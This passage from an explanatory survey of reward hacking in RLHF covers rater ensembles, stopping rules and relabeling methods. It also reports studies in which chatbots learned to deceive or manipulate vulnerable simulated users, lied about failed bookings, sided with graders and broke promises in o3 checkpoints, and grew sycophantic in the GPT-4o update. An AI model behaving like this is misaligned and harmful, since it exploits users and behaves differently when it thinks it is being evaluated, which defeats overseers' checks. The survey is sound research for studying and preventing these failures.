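All these ensembles learned from a single source of labels. A developer could instead train a separate reward model for each pool of raters, which would also average out group error. In the earlier worked example, which had 16 responses and four raters per response, recruiting the four raters from four pools instead of one would raise the real gain from 1.25 to 1.31. Shared error would remain, and none of the four pools could serve as a held-out check.

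Most work on group ensembles aims at fairness instead. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, set out to protect small groups, whose preferences have little influence on a single reward model. Their method works as follows:

1. Start with one reward model for each group, without knowing who belongs to which.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
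3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeat the last two steps until the groups settle.
4. Train the policy, and at each step improve it for the group whose average score is currently lowest.

This allows a response to displease one group, as long as that group's scores are high enough on average. Worst-case scoring instead takes the lowest score for each response.

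Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method by using GPT-4 to simulate raters with two different sets of preferences. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 71.6% of the time and the minority's 42.0% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Policies trained with that imbalance beat the starting model only about 45% of the time when judged by the minority's preferences. Across three pairs of groups, the method's win rate was between 54.5% and 60% for every group.

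Part of that improvement comes from the data, because the new method appears to have learned from equal numbers of raters in each group. A single reward model trained on the same balance still satisfied one group in each pair less than the other. Compared with that model, the new method raised the less satisfied group's win rate by 8 points in one pair, about 3 points in another and less than 1 point in the third. The test had only 50 prompts, so differences this small could easily be chance. GPT-4 judged the results, so the study doesn't show how real members of either group would have responded.

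Later papers describe problems with the method. *MPO* (2025) reports that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models is expensive. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) argues that the original method treats groups as if they had nothing in common. Its own method learns a set of features from all groups and lets each group weight them differently.

Whether to protect the least satisfied group depends on why the groups disagree. Suppose two groups score one response 9 and 2, and both score another response 4. Mean scoring selects the first response, and worst-case scoring selects the second. If the first response contains an invented statistic that only one group noticed, the second response is the better choice. But if the first is a blunt answer that one group likes and the other finds rude, worst-case scoring rejects an answer some people valued highly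 for one nobody likes much. With more groups, one group's dislike will rule out a response more often. A small group's reward model also has less data, so its errors can affect what the policy learns.

The votes alone aren't enough to tell which kind of disagreement it is. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, treat split votes as real differences in preference and give each response both an average score and a variance. They prove that pairwise comparisons can't determine the scale of these numbers, because doubling every average and standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged. With uncertainty weighting, however, doubling the scale can change which response wins, because it doubles the average but quadruples the penalty. Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels, which record whether a response exceeds a low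 and a high quality threshold.

Even an accurate variance doesn't distinguish disagreements about values from those caused by mistakes. A developer could show both groups the relevant facts and ask them to vote again. Disagreements caused by mistakes should then shrink, while those about values should remain.

### When to stop training

The simplest stopping rule is a KL budget, a limit the developer sets on how far the policy may move from its starting model before training ends. The right budget depends on the reward model, so setting it requires some earlier measurement of true quality. A policy can also do a lot of damage without moving far.

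In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward formula counted citations, legal jargon and words, regardless of whether the answer was correct. The researchers tested three early checkpoints on 84 held-out questions. They also scored how lawyerly the answers looked, which they had intended as a warning sign.

| Training step | KL divergence | Proxy score | Accuracy | Lawyerly appearance |
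|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 0.500 | 0.890 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 0.440 | 0.916 |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 0.333 | 0.937 |

Accuracy fell by 17 points while the KL divergence stayed very small. Even if the logged divergence is a per-token average, the total for a 200-token answer would be only about 1.5, which is roughly what best-of-11 selection produces and lower than the KL limit most developers would set.

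A second rule is ordinary early stopping, in which the developer ends training once a held-out score has clearly declined and goes back to the best version. Accuracy would have worked as the held-out score here. The number of correct answers fell from 42 to 37 to 28, and the first drop could easily be chance, so a cautious developer would have stopped at step 45. Training continued to step 476, by which time accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen from 50.0% to 7.2%.

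Most of that later collapse came from missing answers. The model filled its 256-token limit with legal prose, and only 10.9% of its responses still contained an answer in the required format. A human reader looking for a yes or no would have noticed that the answers were missing. But the study used one training run and a crude formula, so it is weak evidence of how quickly quality falls when people supply the ratings.

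A developer who used the score for lawyerly appearance to decide when to stop training would never have stopped. The score depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy also rewarded, so it rose at every checkpoint.

The same can happen with held-out raters. In this invented example, quality peaks at the third checkpoint while an error that flatters the system keeps growing:

| Checkpoint | Quality | Error | Score from raters who share none of the error | Score from raters who share half | Score from raters who share all |
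|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | **1.2** | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | **1.7** | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | **2.7** |

Held-out raters who share none of the training raters' error show the right time to stop, while those who share half of it show a stopping point one checkpoint too late. If they share all of it, their score keeps rising as long as the error grows faster than quality falls, and adding more raters of the same kind would only measure that misleading trend more precisely.

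Eisenstein and colleagues found this kind of difference between two AI judges. One was a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the models that guided training. The other was not trained on those data, and it detected more cases in which further training made the policy worse. A developer who relied on the first judge would have stopped training later, or not at all.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

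Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a rule that doesn't need a held-out score. It applies to an agent that moves between a finite number of states and has a finite number of actions in each. The researchers describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's total reward is then the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the reward for each action, so both policies and rewards are vectors. The rule assumes that the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward is at most θ, and it stops before the first step for which

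$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert$$

Here *J* is a policy's total proxy reward, η is the policy's vector of frequencies, and ‖*R*‖ is the length of the proxy's vector, counting only directions in which a policy can move. The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of movement.

At first the policy can move straight in the proxy's direction, so the proxy's gain per unit of movement is at its maximum. Later the policy reaches limits, such as an action that it already takes every time, and has to change direction. If its path is now at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the gain has fallen to cos φ times its maximum. The true reward's direction may be up to θ further from the path, so the true reward can start to fall once φ and θ add up to more than 90 degrees, which is when cos φ drops below sin θ. Training should therefore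 stop when the gain per unit of movement falls below half its maximum if θ is 30 degrees, or below 87% of its maximum if θ is 60 degrees.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids with up to 14 squares on each side. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, but never fell with it. Stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because the rule ends training as soon as any reward within the angle θ could fall, even if most of them, including the true one, would have kept rising.

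The guarantee depends on the bound on θ. If the true angle is larger, the result can be as bad as with no rule. For a system trained on ratings, a developer might estimate θ by comparing the reward model with held-out raters. That comparison leaves out any error the held-out raters share with the training raters, so the estimate could be too small. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgment where it is available. The frequencies are also hard to measure. In large environments, developers can only estimate them from samples, which may be expensive and noisy. Language models are an extreme case because every partial text is a different state.

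### Choosing what to relabel

Ensembles and stopping rules use the labels a developer already has. Iterated relabeling, which Bai and colleagues used for their assistant, adds comparisons of the latest policy's responses and retrains the reward model on them. This corrects errors in the reward model that the policy has learned to exploit, if people can recognize the problem, but each round requires more ratings and another training run.

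A developer could try to save a round by collecting the new labels before training, on responses from the starting model. But the exploit may still be rare at that stage. If 1.6% of responses contain it, a sample of eight has only a 12% chance of including at least one.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose envelope sampling, a way to choose more useful responses. They begin with an AI judge and consider every reward function close enough to the judge's scores that it could be the true one. Training on each of these functions would produce a different policy. For each response, they take the highest probability any of these policies would give it, then rescale these values to add up to one. Samples from this distribution, the envelope, include responses that are rare now but could become common after training.

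The developer first trains a policy against the uncorrected judge and samples responses from it, then keeps each response with a probability that is higher for rarer responses. Experts label the kept responses, and the developer uses their labels to correct the judge before the real training begins.

The method comes with a bound on how much worse the final policy can be than one trained on the true reward. With β as the weight of the KL penalty, the loss is at most

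$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\, C\, \mathrm{Var}(h - r)$$

where *h* is the true reward, *r* is the corrected judge's score, and the variance is over the responses chosen for labeling. *C* measures how badly those responses can underrepresent what a trained policy might write, and the envelope makes its worst case as small as possible. The bound assumes that the true reward is close to the original judge, which Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge developers usually can't verify.

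One test of the method used trivia questions for which a user had suggested a wrong answer. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's, and it chose the user's 3.1% of the time. Optimizing against a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised this to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, but it was 2.1% after 256 labels on answers drawn by envelope sampling. Collecting a label for every possible answer took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the ordinary model.

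The other test was more realistic. A small language model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments, and an AI judge scored how complete they were. The judge rewarded notes that recorded vital signs such as blood pressure, even when the model had made them up. The researchers labeled eight notes, had another AI model rewrite the judge's instructions based on those labels, and then trained the note-writing model.

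| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the exploit, though quality was barely better than the starting model's. An AI model supplied both the expert labels and the quality scores, so the experiment doesn't show how well physicians' labels would have worked.

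Dandapanthula and colleagues found that training against the flawed judge and labeling what the resulting policy writes is not enough when the judge overrates several kinds of bad responses to different degrees. The most overrated kind probably crowds out the others, which then stay hidden until a later round. Lyu and colleagues saw something similar when they blocked one exploit and the policy soon learned another.

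Formenti and colleagues use ensemble disagreement to find comparisons worth labeling. They trained one language model to write responses on which their five preference models would agree, and another to write alternatives on which the preference models would disagree. Comparisons on which the ensemble was wrong and showed unusually high disagreement made up 9.6% of the trained models' comparisons, up from 4.4% before training. About half of the ensemble's errors on the trained models' comparisons came without unusually high disagreement. The researchers haven't yet tested whether labeling comparisons found this way makes the preference models harder to exploit.

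Both methods determine which responses people see, but people can correct only the errors they can recognize. If a note includes an invented blood pressure reading, a physician who has the transcript can tell that blood pressure never came up, but a rater who sees only the note can't and may reward the invented number, as the judge did.

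## Systems that behave differently depending on who is rating

A check with held-out raters works only if the system treats them the way it treats everyone else. It may not, because a chatbot's answer depends on all the text it receives, including the user's words, earlier messages and any stored notes about the user. If people who are easy to exploit write differently from the held-out raters, training can produce a system that exploits those people but behaves well with the raters. Even BERT, a much weaker model than today's chatbots, could often identify which crowdworker had written a question.

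Such a system need not be hiding anything. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, an essay on training in changing environments, points out that a model may behave well throughout an evaluation and very differently elsewhere, without being aware of this tendency.

### Chatbots that singled out vulnerable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how this can happen when users supply the ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, in rounds. In each round, it talked with users simulated by other AI models, who gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. Training then made it more likely to give the kinds of replies that had earned a thumbs up. The researchers built four settings in which a harmful reply could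 earn better feedback than a good one.

| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
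| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds when every user gave feedback of this kind. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Most real users wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to use drugs, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy setting with a mixed population. Some users had background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded encouragement. The others seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them and to advise everyone else appropriately. It also learned this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

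Each reply gets feedback only from the person who receives it, so once the chatbot can tell vulnerable users from the other 98%, the majority's good judgment has no effect on how it treats the vulnerable users. If the chatbot had to give everyone the same answer, the majority's feedback would outweigh that of the vulnerable users, and training would suppress the harmful replies.

### Why filters and safety training didn't fix it

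Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety data into the training. This did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the total, but it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were poor at detecting the harmful behavior. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as it had before training. A fixed set of test questions can miss such behavior if it lacks the cues that mark a vulnerable user, just as a panel of raters can miss it if no one on the panel is vulnerable.

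GPT-4o-mini then screened the training conversations and vetoed harmful ones. The versions tested included a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and one that trained the chatbot against vetoed replies instead of discarding them. Screening often helped, but no version was best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. In the therapy and political settings, the screen removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that got through.

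Held-out human raters would probably do well on the therapy conversations, where the harm is obvious to anyone but the person being encouraged. But they would have to see conversations with vulnerable users, not just their own. In the booking setting, raters can't tell from the chat alone that the tool failed, so they would also need the tool's records.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning can fail to expose harmful behavior. When the researchers gave a trained chatbot a private scratchpad, it almost always justified its harmful replies as good for the user.

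AI models played all the users in the experiment, and the researchers call the advice setting unrealistic. Real people may reveal their weaknesses less clearly than a written background description does, and their feedback is noisier. Testing with real users would be expensive and, in these settings, ethically difficult. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to find a small vulnerable group when the cues and rewards are present, but not how often they are present in practice.

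As Williams and colleagues acknowledge, paid raters are also harder to target than users. The model usually knows nothing about who will judge its answer, so it can learn only exploits that work on raters on average. This does not apply when raters hold the conversations themselves, as the crowdworkers did for the 52-billion-parameter assistant.

### Finding a rare vulnerability with a panel

If a share *p* of people are vulnerable, the chance that a random panel of *n* people includes at least one of them is

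$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The table gives the results for three values of *p*.

| Share of people who are vulnerable | Chance with a panel of 20 | Chance with a panel of 50 | People needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 22% | 598 |
| 2% | 33% | 64% | 149 |
| 10% | 88% | 99% | 29 |

A panel of 20 would therefore miss a vulnerability like the one in the therapy setting two times out of three. Even when a panel includes one vulnerable person, that person provides little evidence. To have a 95% chance of including at least three, a developer would need 313 people. These figures also assume that each vulnerable person has the kind of conversation that triggers the behavior, so a panel of any size would miss it if its members asked only for recipes and help with spreadsheets.

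Including vulnerable people among the raters is not enough, because they barely change the average. Suppose ordinary raters prefer the new system 50% of the time and vulnerable raters prefer it 95% of the time. If 2% of raters are vulnerable, the overall rate is 50.9%. A panel of 100 people who each judge 20 pairs has a margin of error of about 3 points, allowing for the correlation between one person's judgments, so it would almost certainly miss the difference. Even if a huge panel detected it, the developer would see a slight improvement, because the exploited raters prefer the new system.

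Looking at each person's ratings helps, but less than one might expect. Under the same assumptions, if ordinary raters judge 20 pairs each, their win rates have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. In a panel of 149, the most enthusiastic ordinary rater would prefer the new system about 91% of the time through taste and luck alone, so a vulnerable rater at 95% would hardly stand out. With 100 pairs each, the most enthusiastic ordinary rater would prefer it about 82% of the time, and the vulnerable rater would be easier to spot. Someone would still have to read that person's conversations to learn whether the system had served them well or exploited them.

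Finding vulnerable people takes fewer raters if the developer recruits from groups where they are likely to be. Suppose all of them belong to one-tenth of the population, such as people who rely heavily on chatbots for emotional support. One in five people in that group is then vulnerable, and sampling 14 people from it is enough for a 95% chance of including at least one who is vulnerable. The group's average preference for the new system would be 59%, compared with 50% for everyone else. A developer who compares dozens of groups will find some gaps this large by chance, so they need to check any surprising gap with new people from the same group.

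Developers can also keep the request the same and change only what the system is told about the user. Williams and colleagues illustrated their result with two nearly identical users who differed in character and got opposite advice. Ordinary raters could compare such pairs of answers without being vulnerable themselves, but developers have to guess which trait matters. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes training an AI system to answer questions about other models' behavior, such as whether a model treats users differently after inferring something about their identity, and which aspect of identity makes the difference. That is still a research plan, so for now developers have to choose the traits themselves.

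### Systems that try to please the grader

A system could also change its behavior according to what it expects the rater to reward. This is hard to detect because a model that aims for a good grade and a model that aims to help the user act alike whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on such beliefs.

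Simply stating the grader's preference in a prompt wouldn't work well, since a capable model may recognize the test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. The researchers therefore used this procedure:

1. Make two copies of a model.
2. Train one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, according to which the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another.
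3. Train the other copy on documents that reverse the two preferences.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they use each style.

If the documents described only the grader's preference, a helpful model might assume that users shared it. Describing users as having a conflicting preference rules out that explanation. The styles were harmless choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks.

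Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before answering. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when its preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. Of the four tests the researchers analyzed most closely, two showed a clear rise in siding with the grader and two gave mixed results.

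In another test, this one about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it then needed to finish its task. The documents for this test described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who valued honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
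|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's rate of 87% was close to its rate before it learned from any of the documents. Most of the 78-point difference therefore came from a change in the copy that behaved honestly because it believed honesty would be rewarded.

The researchers checked the method on models with known habits. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 points, while the shift in a version of Kimi K2.5 rose from 2 to 15. The method worked less well on a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests. The rise during training may be specific to some models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before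 and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect.

The graders in these documents were automatic, so applying the result to human raters is an inference. If the result does apply, the system would behave the same way for fresh raters as for the training raters, provided both work under the same instructions. The fresh raters would then confirm the gain, and the transfer fraction would be close to 1, even though the system might behave differently with users it doesn't take for graders.

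A different pool of raters might not help much either. In the earlier worked example with four raters per response, another pool confirmed 75% of the proxy gain, because its group error had played no part in training. But a system that could identify the new pool and predict its errors could adapt its responses to them, even if the original raters didn't share those errors. If the two pools' group errors were the same size, the new pool would then confirm 87.5% of the proxy gain, the same as fresh raters from the original pool, although only 50% would be real.

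A panel recruited to check honesty is especially vulnerable to this behavior, since a system that recognized the panel's purpose might be honest only for the panel. It would be safer to have raters judge past conversations from ordinary use, with users' consent, because the system would have had no sign of the check when it wrote its answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, recommends looking for reward-seeking during training as well as after deployment.

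Højmark and colleagues report related findings from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

### Whether more varied raters would help

Recruiting raters from several pools normally makes it harder for a system to exploit any one pool's habits. But *Physics of RL*, a recent essay based on a mathematical toy model, proposes the hypothesis that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This framework could help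 test such hypotheses.

The hypothesis concerns varied training in general, and extending it to varied raters is again an inference. Suppose ten pools of raters each supply a tenth of the ratings and have their own habits. A trick that pleases only one pool works in a tenth of the training, while identifying the pool and adjusting to it works in all of it. With a single pool, the trick would always work and the system would gain nothing from identifying the raters. Adding pools could therefore give a system that adjusts to its raters a greater advantage over one that relies on a single trick.

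A system can behave differently for different pools of raters only if it can tell the pools apart. If each pool writes its own prompts, the prompts may be enough to identify the pool. A developer can prevent this by drawing all prompts from a common source and assigning raters at random after the system has written its answers. The system then has to write for the average rater, and the variety of pools reduces group error as intended. Random assignment isn't possible when a product learns from its users' thumbs up and thumbs down, because the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer.

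## What deployed systems have shown

In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI tested the new version on users, who liked it, but withdrew it within days of release.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made a model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please the user. Training already combined several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as another signal, and it also included changes to memory and newer training data. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

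Several checks before release could have caught this, including an A/B test, in which a company gives some users the new version and compares their behavior with that of users who have the old one.

| Check | Who or what judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test | A small number of users, through thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |
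| Hands-on testing | In-house experts who knew OpenAI's rules for model behavior | Some felt it was slightly off |

No test required for release measured sycophancy. Users liked the update but experts were uneasy about it, and OpenAI launched it because of the users' approval. The rollout began on April 24 and ended the next day. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

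The A/B test failed even though it used fresh raters, because they shared a weakness with the people whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had trained the model. Many people in both groups liked to hear that they were right. With so many users, individual errors largely averaged out, which left mostly shared ones to exploit. The test also counted thumbs ratings, the same signal that training had rewarded. A second A/B test on different users would very probably have had the same result.

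OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much reliance on short-term feedback. Someone praised for a bad business plan may give a thumbs up that day and regret the plan a year later. A short test on new users misses this regret, as the training data did, because both include only early reactions.

It is less clear why two days of general use revealed what the test had not, since the same kinds of people were using the same model. Scale may be part of the answer. If one user in 10,000 complained in writing, a test with 5,000 users would more likely than not produce no complaints, while ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would produce 50,000.

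Accounts also differ on how clearly the experts objected. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found the new version, known internally as HH, too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. If so, the company overruled experts who had identified the exact problem. In both accounts, the people who noticed something wrong were specialists with a written standard to apply, not another sample of users.

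The investigation, republished by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, also reports that OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and tested a handful on users. Four employees said that users preferred the version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares this kind of selection to a step of reinforcement learning, because developers keep a change only if user metrics improve. Choosing one of four versions, for example, uses at most two bits of information about the test users. That is far too little to fit a system to particular people, but it is enough to pick the most flattering version if users generally reward flattery.

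The episode doesn't show how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Neither account includes a comparison with a version that lacked only the thumbs signal. The experiments with simulated users show that feedback alone can produce similar behavior, but not that it did so here.

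OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would give direct feedback before a release. Volunteers may explain what bothers them, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating doesn't show, but they come from roughly the same pool as the users who liked the April update.

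### Training for heart reactions

A Meta experiment isolates the effect of user feedback much better. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts that people can add to responses from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one response in 1,000 receives one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a response would get a heart, using a million responses, 100,000 of which had hearts.

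At first this reward model seemed to predict new reactions very well. The researchers applied it to ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly for hearts. Its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in Meta's A/B tests.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. All three also trained on a helpfulness reward and a safety reward learned from expert annotators. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

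| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Predicted-heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The predicted-heart score rose by 18% in the moderate version and 33% in the aggressive one. Dividing the users' gains by these predicted gains gives ratios of 0.55 and 0.86. These resemble transfer fractions, except that the denominator comes from a reward model rather than the users who trained it. With the paper's margins of error, the first ratio could be from 0.04 to 1.06 and the second from 0.57 to 1.15, so neither can be distinguished from 1. Those ranges are too narrow, because they treat every prompt as independent although one person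 may send many. If correlation between prompts from the same person raised the variance by only 20%, the moderate version's gain would no longer be statistically significant.

The gain carried over to live users, at least for the aggressive version. Some of that gain came from an exploit. In the training data, responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, since people often add one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye when users weren't leaving, sometimes several turns in a row in reply to gibberish. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

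The goodbyes probably account for little of the 28% increase in hearts. If the added goodbyes also doubled the chance of a heart, they would have raised the total by only about 2%. Han and colleagues attribute most of the increase to a more cheerful tone. Length wasn't responsible, because it changed by no more than 2%. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

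Whether a cheerful tone is an improvement depends on what users wanted, but the helpfulness score suggests that the aggressive version's answers were less helpful. Its score was 0.25 points below the baseline's, which on the Bradley–Terry scale means that annotators would be expected to prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. The drop is credible because training was also meant to raise this score. A reward model trained on annotators' judgments therefore revealed a loss that the users' hearts did not. The researchers also found the heart model poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so they expected it to be useful only for tone and style.

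Hearts are an especially narrow check because so few people give them. In 100,000 responses, a 28% gain means about 128 hearts instead of 100, with no opinion recorded for the other 99,872. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to remain active in the second week, but that is only a correlation. Retention can also be a poor measure of quality, as HH's popularity suggests.

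Meta has also run this kind of loop for longer. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 generations of a social chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, refined with data from internal and real-user traffic. In seven-day A/B tests between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight newly deployed models increased engagement, with gains of up to 19.4% in engagement depth. Quality also improved on at least one measure, instruction following, which rose from 59.2% to 84.8% over the project. But seven-day tests are too short to show whether people later regret the time they spend with a chatbot.

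### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Voters on Chatbot Arena served as held-out raters for the nine tuned models discussed earlier. They are no longer held out when a company uses their votes to decide what to build or publish, as a dispute in 2025 showed.

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the launch post for a family of open-weight models, reported a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. That version ranked second. A different version, the one released for download, ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

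The site's operators published more than 2,000 votes on the experimental version. Its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and often contained emoticons. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." They changed their policies as a result.

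The experimental version did well partly because of how its answers were presented. When the site adjusted for features such as length and formatting, its rank fell from second to fifth. The drop to 32nd is harder to interpret because the two versions may have differed in other ways. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. The Decoder notes that scores were often close and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above some of Anthropic's widely used models.

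Meta's launch post describes the stages of training but doesn't identify the raters, so it isn't known whose preferences shaped the experimental version. Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test sets. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. But he may not have known this firsthand. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he had also said he had almost nothing to do with the company's language models after the first Llama.

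### Luck and taste in Arena votes

More votes on a published model remove the effect of the luck that helped it beat the developer's other variants, but not the advantage the developer gained by choosing or training a model to suit the voters' tastes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before the Llama 4 release. To measure the effect of luck, the researchers secretly submitted two identical copies of a model. They scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

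Arena, the organization that runs the site, replied that the two scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit noise by publishing only the higher score. With margins of about 21 points, the better of two identical copies would be overrated by 6 points on average. The best of 27 would be overrated by about 21 points, which would imply a 53% win rate against a model that is actually its equal.

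The two sides disagreed more about a simulation in which testing many variants raised the best score. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that the figure depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrived.

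Arena also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received another 2,000 votes. This resembles the second panel that judges only the chosen checkpoint. It works best if Arena counts the new votes separately. If Arena pooled them with the 3,000 old ones, between 6 and 7 of the 11 points would remain. Willison complained that Arena's first replies did not address the unpublished scores of withdrawn variants. Without those scores, outsiders can't tell how much selection took place.

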